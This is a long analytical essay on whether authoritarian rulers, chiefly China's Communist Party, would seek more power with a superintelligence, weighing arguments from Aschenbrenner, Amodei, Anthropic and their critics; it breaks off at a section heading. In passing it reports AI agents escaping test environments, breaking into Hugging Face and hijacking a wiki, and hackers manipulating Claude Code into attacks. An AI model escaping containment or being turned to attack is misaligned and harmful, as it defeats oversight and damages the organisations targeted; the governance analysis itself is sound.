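# Authoritarian Control of Superintelligence and What It Means for AI Governance

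## The question and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and AI research. No such system exists yet, as far as anyone outside the AI companies knows. One debate in AI governance is whether the rulers of an authoritarian state that controlled a superintelligence would want, and take, more power than they seek now. Most people who ask this have China in mind. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules the only country besides the United States whose AI laboratories are near the front of the field.

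The question matters for policy because "what about China?" is a common reply to proposals to slow AI down. In September 2026 several technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called for "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, treats the decision as a trade-off between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of losing the American lead. The size of the second risk depends on what China's rulers would do if they were ahead. Amodei holds that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but finds Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Losing the lead would be a setback if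 the CCP used superintelligence to do roughly what it does today, only faster, but a reasonable person might accept considerable technical risk to prevent the CCP from using it to dominate other countries.

### The basic terms

A superintelligent system could plan a country's defence, manage its economy and design its own successor, all better than the best human teams. A system that outdid every mathematician at proofs but could not handle a negotiation would not qualify. Writers also use looser terms, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and Anthropic's "transformative AI", which the company pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. The difference matters because some of the harms people fear do not require anything close to superintelligence. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy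 paper on competition with China, the CCP already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Anthropic is an interested party because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and lobbies for limits on China's access to chips.

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections and whose rulers face few independent checks. China is the main example, and North Korea is a more extreme one. Those checks vary in strength. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor listed voters, a free press, the judiciary and a large number of nonprofits as things that might stop someone in the United States from using early AGI to concentrate power. The contributor also granted that the Chinese Communist Party's control over China is not total, though it is much greater than the control Western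 governments have at home.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of everyone whose job is to direct them, and that people cannot correct or stop them. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. These are small examples of only the first part of the definition, because OpenAI could still pause its work and cancel a release. The worry is that nobody could correct or stop a superintelligent system.

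Two further terms describe what rulers might do at home. Entrenchment means making their hold on power much harder to end. Lock-in is the extreme case, a political order so stable that it could last indefinitely. Dictatorships have usually been able to end because soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can change sides, or the dictator can die and leave successors who want something else, as happened in Spain after Franco's death in 1975. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. Rulers who replaced half their police informers with software would be entrenching themselves. It would be lock-in if AI ran the police and the army and went on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions against the ruler's own heirs.

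The corresponding term for relations between states is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. An example would be AI that could find and disable every other country's nuclear weapons before anyone launched them. Most leads are much smaller. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That advantage would have been serious but far from decisive.

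Entrenchment at home and expansion abroad are often mentioned together in this debate, but they should be treated separately because a government can have either without the other. North Korea's ruling family has held power for three generations without enlarging its territory. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost them within three months, and were out of office by the end of 1983. The first victims of entrenchment are the state's own people, while those of expansion are people elsewhere. It is also unclear how one would affect the other. Rulers with nothing to fear at home might turn outward because they were free to, or they might lose a reason for foreign adventures because they no longer needed to rally the public.

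### Three senses of "more ambitious"

The prediction that superintelligence would amplify a state's ambitions could mean any of three things. China's claim to Taiwan helps distinguish them because the claim is old and public. The People's Republic has claimed the island since 1949 but has never governed it. Its government says it prefers peaceful unification but has not ruled out force.

In the first sense, an old aim becomes easier to pursue. Suppose AI allowed the Chinese military to track every missile battery on Taiwan, direct thousands of drones at once and shut down the island's power grid. An invasion that looks ruinous today might then look feasible, even though China's leaders wanted the same thing as before. Early signs of this are already visible. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.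 An easier invasion need not mean more bloodshed, since a Taiwanese government that saw no chance of holding out might give in without a fight. But China would have more power, and Taiwan's people would have lost their say in how they are governed.

In the second sense, the rulers form a new aim. After taking Taiwan, or realising that they easily could, they might begin to want a veto over Japan's choice of allies or a say in who governs the Philippines. Today's policy documents are not much help in predicting such an aim, because it does not exist yet. Even if Beijing made such a demand in 2035, an observer would have trouble telling whether the ambition was new or one the leadership had kept quiet about while it was out of reach.

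The third sense concerns restraints. China's leaders might want Taiwan now and consider the likely losses acceptable, yet hold back because other people can obstruct them: generals who doubt the plan, officials who drag their feet, conscripts who might not fight. If AI does the work of the soldiers and officials and monitors everyone else, those people lose their power to refuse. A restraint differs from a loss that rulers weigh and may decide to accept, because a general who refuses to give the order can stop them whatever they have decided. The distinction blurs in practice, since public anger over casualties can be both a loss they weigh and a restraint on them.

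The same blockade could follow from any of the three senses, so they might look identical from Taipei. The distinction matters when people argue about how far China would go. Someone who believes that China's aims stop at its existing claims can fully accept the first sense and reject the second, and should still expect Taiwan to be in more danger. The third sense could also apply to an elected government, if AI weakened the people and institutions that can refuse its orders.

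### The assumption that the state is in control

All of this assumes that the state would control the system, so that the AI would do what the rulers wanted. Some people reject this assumption because they think no state could control a superintelligence. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the post that opened a LessWrong discussion of Chinese and American AGI, grants it only for the sake of argument. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, and the same doubt applies equally to Beijing.

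Even if the state can control a superintelligence, "the state" could mean one leader, the Party's top committee, the army, or the engineers who run the servers and know how the system works. These people may want different things. A superintelligence that obeyed only the general secretary would change Chinese politics differently from one that answered to the whole leadership, and the third sense of ambition depends largely on that difference.

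### The position in late 2026

American companies lead, and Chinese laboratories are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. Raschka took each model's score on a common index and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. Moonshot had been offering the model through its own service since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi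 K3.1 Pro*, and counting back from that date gives 52 days.

Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capabilities index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14; its data run to about the end of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro does worse on Epoch's index than on Raschka's. A reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that an OpenAI model had first passed Kimi's score on Epoch's index in April, six months before Kimi's release. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says six to nine. In a discussion that the think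 tank CFR published, Chris McGuire cited a joint US and UK government assessment that put the earlier Kimi K3 nearer six months behind in cyber capabilities, although Moonshot had claimed rough parity with the best American models. Overall, the gap seems to be three to nine months, probably around six. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, instead gives the gap as about 3 percent in performance. This figure is compatible with the others, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. All of these comparisons leave out whatever the laboratories have built and kept private.

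China's main constraint is chips. Estimates of the American advantage in total computing power range from about seven to one (Wang) to about nine to one (Parrack). The Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's leading AI chips at five to eight times the power of the best from Huawei, China's main designer, and Huawei also makes far fewer chips. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, account for much of this gap. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting deficit as large and growing, though it may not last. CEPA, another think tank, expects China to develop its own advanced chipmaking in the long term, while Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to American ones.

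Chinese models lag American ones by only a few months despite a seven-fold or nine-fold disadvantage in computing, partly because Chinese engineers are skilled and partly because some of China's capability comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list the American sources as smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models as research tools, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They conclude that the present gap is a poor guide to pacing, and that the more useful measure is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion argued that a more realistic choice is whether China reaches AGI six to 12 months after America or three to six months after, since hardly anyone gets to decide between AGI in America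 and AGI in China.

The Chinese laboratories are companies, and the CCP does not run them from day to day. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek, and Alibaba, an internet retailer, makes the Qwen models. But they are still under the Party's jurisdiction, and no court or election can protect them from its orders. Wang writes that their leaders cannot forget how the state turned its regulators on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, and other technology entrepreneurs in 2020. Beijing already steers some of the laboratories' most important decisions. It wants them to buy Chinese chips even though American ones are better, so laboratories short of computing power have to work around restrictions from both Beijing and Washington.

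## The case that authoritarian control would be a catastrophe

The people who most fear a Chinese lead think it could end in a dictatorship that covers the whole world and that nobody can overthrow. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI can do the work of police, soldiers and informers, so a ruler who has enough of it no longer needs those people to cooperate.
2. A lead in AI tends to grow, because AI increasingly does the research that produces its more capable successors. This is known as recursive self-improvement.
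3. A state that gets far enough ahead can overpower all the others.
4. An authoritarian state in that position could impose its rule on everyone, and nobody inside or outside it would have the means to end that rule.

The fourth step needs both the first and the third. If a dictatorship made itself immune to revolt but stayed within its borders, other countries would still be free and could pressure it or take in its refugees. If a state dominated the world but still relied on people to run its empire, those people could change their minds. Moscow's control of Eastern Europe ended in 1989 partly because a new Soviet leader declined to send in the army.

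All four steps concern what such a state could do, but the catastrophe also requires its rulers to choose to do it.

### Aschenbrenner's early version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, in a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He begins with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a few months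 might suffice if AI improved itself quickly enough.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what a large gap in weapons can do, but weaker evidence about a gap in AI, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn a lead in AI into military power, though he grants that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow this.

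In the dictator's own country, he writes, millions of robots would police the population. AI systems loyal to the dictator would assess every citizen for dissent, with the help of nearly perfect lie detection. A single leader could control the whole army and police force, which would obey every order, so there would be no more coups or popular uprisings. In Romania in December 1989, the army joined the protesters and Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days, but robots would have kept shooting as ordered.

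Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies to be able to experiment and correct their mistakes. A dictatorship that nobody could remove would take away that ability, even if its founders meant well. Because this argument does not depend on American values being superior, it is harder to dismiss as anti-communism, but it also applies well beyond China. He writes that anyone who held such power would find it difficult to resist using it.

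The second step creates a difficulty for people who worry about China in particular. If leads grow by themselves, the American lead should grow too, unless China finds a way to break the pattern. Aschenbrenner's main answer was that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the important algorithms, or even a finished model, and then overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. He also expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, which would favour China because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. So far, however, a shortage of chips has limited Chinese laboratories more than electricity has.

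### Amodei's four tools

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He worries, among other things, that a dictator might own this "country of geniuses". Today's autocrats are limited by how cruel their enforcers are willing to be, but autocrats who used AI as their enforcer would not be. If one country's military controlled the geniuses and other countries had nothing similar, Amodei thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. Together, he thinks, these two dangers could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship, although he says he is not suggesting that any of his scenarios is certain or even likely.

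He lists four tools that such a government could use. The first is a force of millions or billions of autonomous armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one. They could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance. Powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly.

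Propaganda is the third tool. Amodei points to people who have formed romantic attachments to chatbots or developed delusions while using them, and reasons that an AI agent that had interacted with someone for years could have far more influence. He thinks it might be able to brainwash many people, perhaps most. The fourth tool is strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. The AI would plan a country's diplomacy, research and wars, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

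The evidence for these tools is uneven. Drones already do much of the killing in Ukraine, although people still direct most of them, and reading everyone's messages would extend what several governments do now. The claim about propaganda has much less support. Some people have come to believe strange things after months of talking to a chatbot, but that doesn't show that a government could choose what most of its citizens believe.

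One objection is that other countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyber defences. Amodei replies that they would need comparably powerful AI, and that recursive self-improvement might make it impossible for them to catch up with the leading country. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter that country. He fears that even if several powers kept up with one another, the world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government safe from the others and from its own people.

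AI that made the Communist Party impossible to remove would be a disaster for many of China's 1.4 billion people, even if no other country were affected. China might not need to lead in AI for this to happen, since models a few months behind the best would probably be enough to monitor a population that had no AI of its own. Amodei says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. An American victory would not necessarily prevent it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal, once it is clear who will win, that includes a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

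### Why the CCP comes first

Amodei ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression, and he puts the CCP first. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its autocratic government runs a high-tech surveillance state and has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. Amodei says no other country combines these features to the same degree. North Korea is more repressive, but it has almost no AI industry.

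Democracies with strong AI come second. AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the laws and customs that stop it from turning its army on its own citizens. Amodei proposes limits on what democracies may do with these tools. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third. They cannot build the best models, but they could seize the data centres and run the models inside. AI companies come last. Amodei, who heads one, finds it "somewhat awkward" to include them, but says that they could manipulate their enormous numbers of users. The companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

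None of the three criteria is a desire to rule other countries. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, cites this to argue that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic that does not make a country a threat to others. The objection is fair but slightly overstated, because the Party's treatment of the Uyghurs is some evidence of how it would treat any foreigners it came to rule, though much weaker evidence that it would try to rule them.

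### What the CCP already does with AI

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, bases its argument about the danger to citizens on the same point about human enforcers, and adds current examples. Security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. Anthropic also says that China has exported such technology to other autocrats, who use it to stifle dissent. These examples show AI making human enforcers more effective but not yet replacing them, since the campaign in Xinjiang also required large numbers of police officers and officials.

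China's use of AI abroad so far is mostly espionage and preparation for war. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee about an operation the company had detected that September. Hackers who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. The Chinese military hopes that what its strategists call "intelligentization" will help it catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

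Anthropic also explains why a lead might grow. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and once AI does much of the research, the advantage compounds. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had begun in earnest over the summer, at Anthropic and across the industry. That makes the second step less speculative than it was when Aschenbrenner wrote, although the process won't necessarily keep accelerating.

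The two scenarios in *2028* are milder than the rest of its argument suggests. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and democracies set the rules for AI. In the bad one, China is still a few months behind, but it puts its models to use more quickly, sells cheap AI to much of the developing world and has hackers inside critical infrastructure in most countries. That would be a serious setback for democracies, but far short of a world dictatorship. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line.

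Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that even the milder version claims too much. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, and compares the idea to the old belief that the internet would make every country democratic. He also disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. This history is a strong reason to doubt that AI like today's would quickly transform an army. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could do much of the slow work of reorganisation itself. One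 reader replied to Ding that he barely considers how fast AI might improve.

### What the rulers would want

These authors write at length about drones, chips and surveillance, but much less about why the CCP would want to dominate the world. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know its intentions, then lists reasons for suspicion: the Party's reverence for Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and censorship, Xi Jinping's indefinite rule, the threats to Taiwan and the pursuit of a world order centred on China. Most of these concern people the Party already governs. Taiwan and the world order are the main exceptions, and China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI.

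Amodei's later essay has the same gap. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", which is a claim about capacity. Bauschard uses a term from competitive debating to call the argument "an incomplete link chain", because it goes from China being authoritarian and possibly taking the lead to China being able to dominate democracies, with too little in between. Anthropic's *2028* does say what the CCP wants, but only that it wants to lead in AI and have the stronger military, both of which the American government wants too.

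Chhabra makes the fullest attempt to fill the gap. He told the senators that the CCP seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies and supply chains. His main example is "dual circulation", a strategy he says would free China from foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. He sees revolutionary ambition in Xi's remarks about changes unseen in a hundred years. He also quotes John Garnaut, a former Australian government adviser, who said in 2017 that Xi's "project of total ideological control does not stop at China's borders".

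Only the last of these comes close to supporting the argument. A government can want others to depend on its exports without wanting to govern them, and Xi's remark about a changing world could mean many things. Garnaut describes an ambition that reaches beyond China, but this is an outsider's interpretation of Xi's ideology, and a country can export an ideology without trying to conquer others. All of Chhabra's evidence also concerns what the Party wants given the means it has now.

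The best defence of the argument is that it does not require much certainty about the CCP's intentions. Aschenbrenner allows that the CCP might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but thinks the world should not bet its freedom on it. If the result could be permanent, even a modest chance of bad intentions is alarming. Trusting Xi would not be enough either, since his successors would inherit the same power and might have different aims. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show how likely it is, and similar reasoning would apply to any government that got far enough ahead.

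### The commercial interest

Critics suspect a commercial motive when an AI company makes this case so forcefully. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In January, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that some critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others brought up its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

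Chinese critics say much the same. A centre at Fudan University finds that Amodei's policy proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. The state-run Global Times went further in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry dismissed his warning as "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Chinese government and its newspapers are interested parties too.

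The *2028* paper does not discuss Anthropic's own stake, but the company's leaders have responded to accusations of self-interest elsewhere. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of seeking rules that favour it, and says it has tried to put "prudence over profit". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. However, he also reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it openly disagreed with government policy, so its outspokenness does not seem to have cost it much.

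Chhabra gives the most concrete example of a sacrifice. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, and he says no other leading AI company had done so. Anthropic must have lost some customers, but the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra estimated that the American lead might be about 18 months without such copying. The ban therefore serves both Anthropic's business and its concern about the CCP, so it is hard to infer the company's motive from it.

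Ding was surprised that the *2028* paper had caused so little debate. He suggests that many of the people best qualified to criticise it hope to work for Anthropic or already work there, including several former Biden administration officials.

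## The case that China's aims are limited

People who think China's aims are limited accept most of what Amodei and Aschenbrenner say about Chinese surveillance, but deny that repression at home reveals much about foreign policy. They judge China by its conduct abroad, which they think has been fairly good. They also warn that treating China as an aggressor could make it act like one. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for defence alarms other states, which arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe.

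### Three threats in one phrase

Panickssery applies this view to the AI race in *China Derangement Syndrome*. He collects warnings about a Chinese victory from people including Altman, Amodei, Aschenbrenner, the investor Marc Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz, and finds that they shift between three threats. The first is that China overthrows the American government and controls it, perhaps along with the rest of the world. The second is that China wins a cold war, becoming richer and more admired than the United States, and other countries copy its way of governing. The third is that China uses AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow, whereas an American victory would have allowed the United States to overthrow it.

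Panickssery thinks people usually take such warnings to mean capture, but the passage he quotes from Amodei is about autocracies that nobody could reform or remove. That is a reason to fear for Chinese citizens, but it threatens Americans only if they were planning to remove the Chinese government, which Panickssery calls a bellicose position. This is a little unfair, since someone can dread a permanent dictatorship in China without wanting to attack it. But he is right to separate the threats, because they justify different sacrifices. An American might accept a large risk of losing control of AI to avoid foreign rule, but probably not to keep a country like Brazil from admiring the Chinese government.

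Panickssery finds almost nothing in China's record to support the fear of capture. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and many allies. China spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on its military, half the American share, and has promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. Panickssery also quotes Henry Kissinger, who thought Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere and China does not try to convert anyone.

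Panickssery overstates some of this. He writes that China has never attacked a country it did not border or covertly tried to topple a foreign government, but Mao's government armed communist rebels in Burma and Thailand for years. Excluding wars with neighbours also leaves out most of China's modern wars, including those in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. And although China spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on its military, its economy is so large that this is the second-largest military budget in the world. Still, Communist China has never tried to govern a distant country, which is what capture would require. Panickssery concedes that a European could have been just as relaxed about the United States in 1895, shortly before its ambitions grew along with its power.

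### What Chinese leaders say they want

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) give the most thorough scholarly defence of the limited-aims view in *What Does China Want?*, published in the journal International Security. They used software to analyse about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Their main sources were the Party newspaper People's Daily, the Party's policy magazine Qiushi, and speeches by senior officials. They focused on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is a status quo power, one that broadly accepts the existing order, and that it cares mainly about its borders, sovereignty and trade.

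The phrases that alarm foreigners turned out to be rare or mostly about domestic matters. "Struggle" usually refers to problems such as corruption and poverty, according to Sinica's review of the article. *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, reports that the phrase about the rising East had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. Kang, Wong and Chan also read 290 speeches that Xi and two of his foreign ministers gave between 2012 and 2025, and found no mention of a desire to set the world's rules alone.

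Their other evidence comes from China's conduct. The Qing dynasty ruled about 13 million square kilometres at its height, and China covers about 9.4 million today, yet Beijing does not demand the lost land in Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. In the 1960s it gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby to settle a dispute with North Korea. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. Even the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea, goes back to an 11-dash map that the previous, Nationalist government published in 1948, and the Communists removed two of the dashes.

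The speeches are the weaker half of this evidence. In *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that the words are at least what the Party wants its own people to believe. *What Does China Want?*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, goes further, arguing that teaching 1.4 billion people that their country is peaceful makes it harder for the government to contradict the message later. It may not be much harder, since the Party praised its zero-Covid policy for almost three years and then dropped it within weeks in December 2022. One of Pekingnology's readers pointed out that rising powers rarely announce that they want hegemony. Imperial Japan, for example, talked about "co-prosperity". Chinese speeches would probably sound much the same whether or not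 the leadership had larger ambitions.

Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall note in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026) that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a word count based on the country's name will miss. Scobell and He (2026) quote an example in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*. In its national security white paper of May 2025, the Chinese government complained that "some countries" had launched trade and technology wars against it.

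### Doshi's "long game"

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, interprets the Party's language differently. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) uses a database of Party documents, including senior officials' memoirs and daily records, to argue that China has been trying to displace the United States since 1989. In his account, China worked quietly to weaken American power over it after the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to build its own dominance in Asia. Since the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election in 2016, it has pursued both aims worldwide. Doshi interprets Xi's phrase about changes unseen in a century, which Chhabra quoted to the Senate, as announcing this global stage.

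Doshi thinks that by 2049 a Chinese order might include control of Taiwan, the departure of American forces from Japan and South Korea, and deference from China's neighbours. Farther from home, China would have military bases in many regions and "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world.

Doshi's evidence for global aims comes partly from Xi's speeches, which Kang and colleagues also studied. They take the stock phrases roughly at face value, while Doshi treats them as signals to officials that the Party has changed course. Outsiders cannot check either interpretation against what Xi says in private, though the memoirs and daily records Doshi uses come closer to private discussion than newspaper articles do. China's conduct at the United Nations also gives Doshi some support. Kang and colleagues say China wants to preserve the UN system, but the Munich Security Conference's *Munich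 Security Report 2025* (2025) describes China blocking serious attempts to reform the Security Council and working Party principles into UN documents.

Even if Doshi is right, the China he describes has more limited aims than the one Aschenbrenner fears. Doshi describes strategies for displacing the United States "short of war". If they succeeded, the result would be grim for Taiwan and worrying for Japan, but Americans would still choose their own government. Doshi's book gives reason to fear one of the threats Panickssery lists, defeat in a cold war, and one he omits, a China that dominates its own region.

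Scobell and He stand between the two camps. They find Beijing's intentions "remarkably parochial" and think its leaders mainly fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist rule. The 2025 white paper calls keeping the Party in power "the most fundamental thing". Scobell and He do not conclude that China is harmless, and frightened governments can be dangerous. Denny Roy of the East-West Center notes in Asia Times that Mao sent troops into Korea in 1950 partly because he doubted that his new government could survive with an American ally on its border. If Scobell and He are right, American talk of an AI lead that could topple the Party reinforces its leaders' main fear.

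In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Minran Liu of the University of Queensland asks what evidence would persuade people who think China seeks dominance that they are wrong. American policy now offers a partial test, because the second Trump administration has made US commitments in Asia less certain. Soong, writing for the German institute MERICS, argues that China is already exploiting the opportunity this creates in the region. But Da Wei of Tsinghua University doubts that China is eager to replace the United States as the world's leading country, according to Kuo (2025) in the podcast *What Does China Want?*. Both could be right, since Soong is discussing Asia and Da is discussing global leadership.

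### The record on China's borders and beyond

China's treatment of Taiwan has become harsher during 2026. The Chinese coast guard has publicised at least seven patrols east of the island since June, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol* (2026). The latest was on November 30, two days after local elections in which Taiwan's ruling party made large gains. Taiwanese officials believe China is practising for a blockade. *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the patrols routine and lawful but quotes a spokesperson who says the ships have been "strengthening control" over the area. The Lowy Institute's *In face of Chinese certainty, America offers confusion* mentions the alleged inspection of 198 vessels around Taiwan.

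In Pearls and Irritations' *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, Kang and colleagues argue that Taiwan is a special case, and not the first in a list of targets, because China's claim to it is old. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, has written that the Philippines would be a natural next target. The history favours Kang and colleagues, although the claim has been less constant than they suggest. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Taiwan win independence from Japan. Even so, the age of the claim does not make the island's 23 million people any safer. When Kang and colleagues write that China poses no existential threat to places it does not already claim, they leave out Taiwan, the place in most danger.

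Roy accepts that China's territorial claims have grown only modestly, most notably in Bhutan, but objects that China now enforces its old claims much more aggressively. It has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and its ships routinely enter the waters around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. In March 2024 its coast guard injured several Filipino sailors with a water cannon. On the Indian border, a brawl in June 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. One letter writer in *Correspondence* says that even if China's goals have stayed the same, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance" have risen with its capabilities.

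The border settlements are not evidence against this point, because the main examples that Kang and colleagues give date from 2000 or earlier, before most of China's military build-up, when it was much weaker. However, China still applies pressure selectively. Parulekar (2026), in *China in the Indo-Pacific*, found that in January China put more pressure on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines while improving relations with other countries in South and Southeast Asia. This record fits the first sense of amplified ambition, in which a state pursues old aims harder because doing so has become easier. It is much weaker evidence that China has formed new aims.

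China's repression also extends beyond its borders. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million for help in catching each of eight democracy activists who had moved to countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia. Roy adds that China has held foreigners as political hostages and punished Australia economically for requesting an investigation into the origins of Covid. The Party evidently thinks it is entitled to silence critics wherever they live. That doesn't amount to wanting to govern Australia, but it means that exiles and their relatives would have reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence even if China never sent a soldier abroad.

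### What China wants AI for

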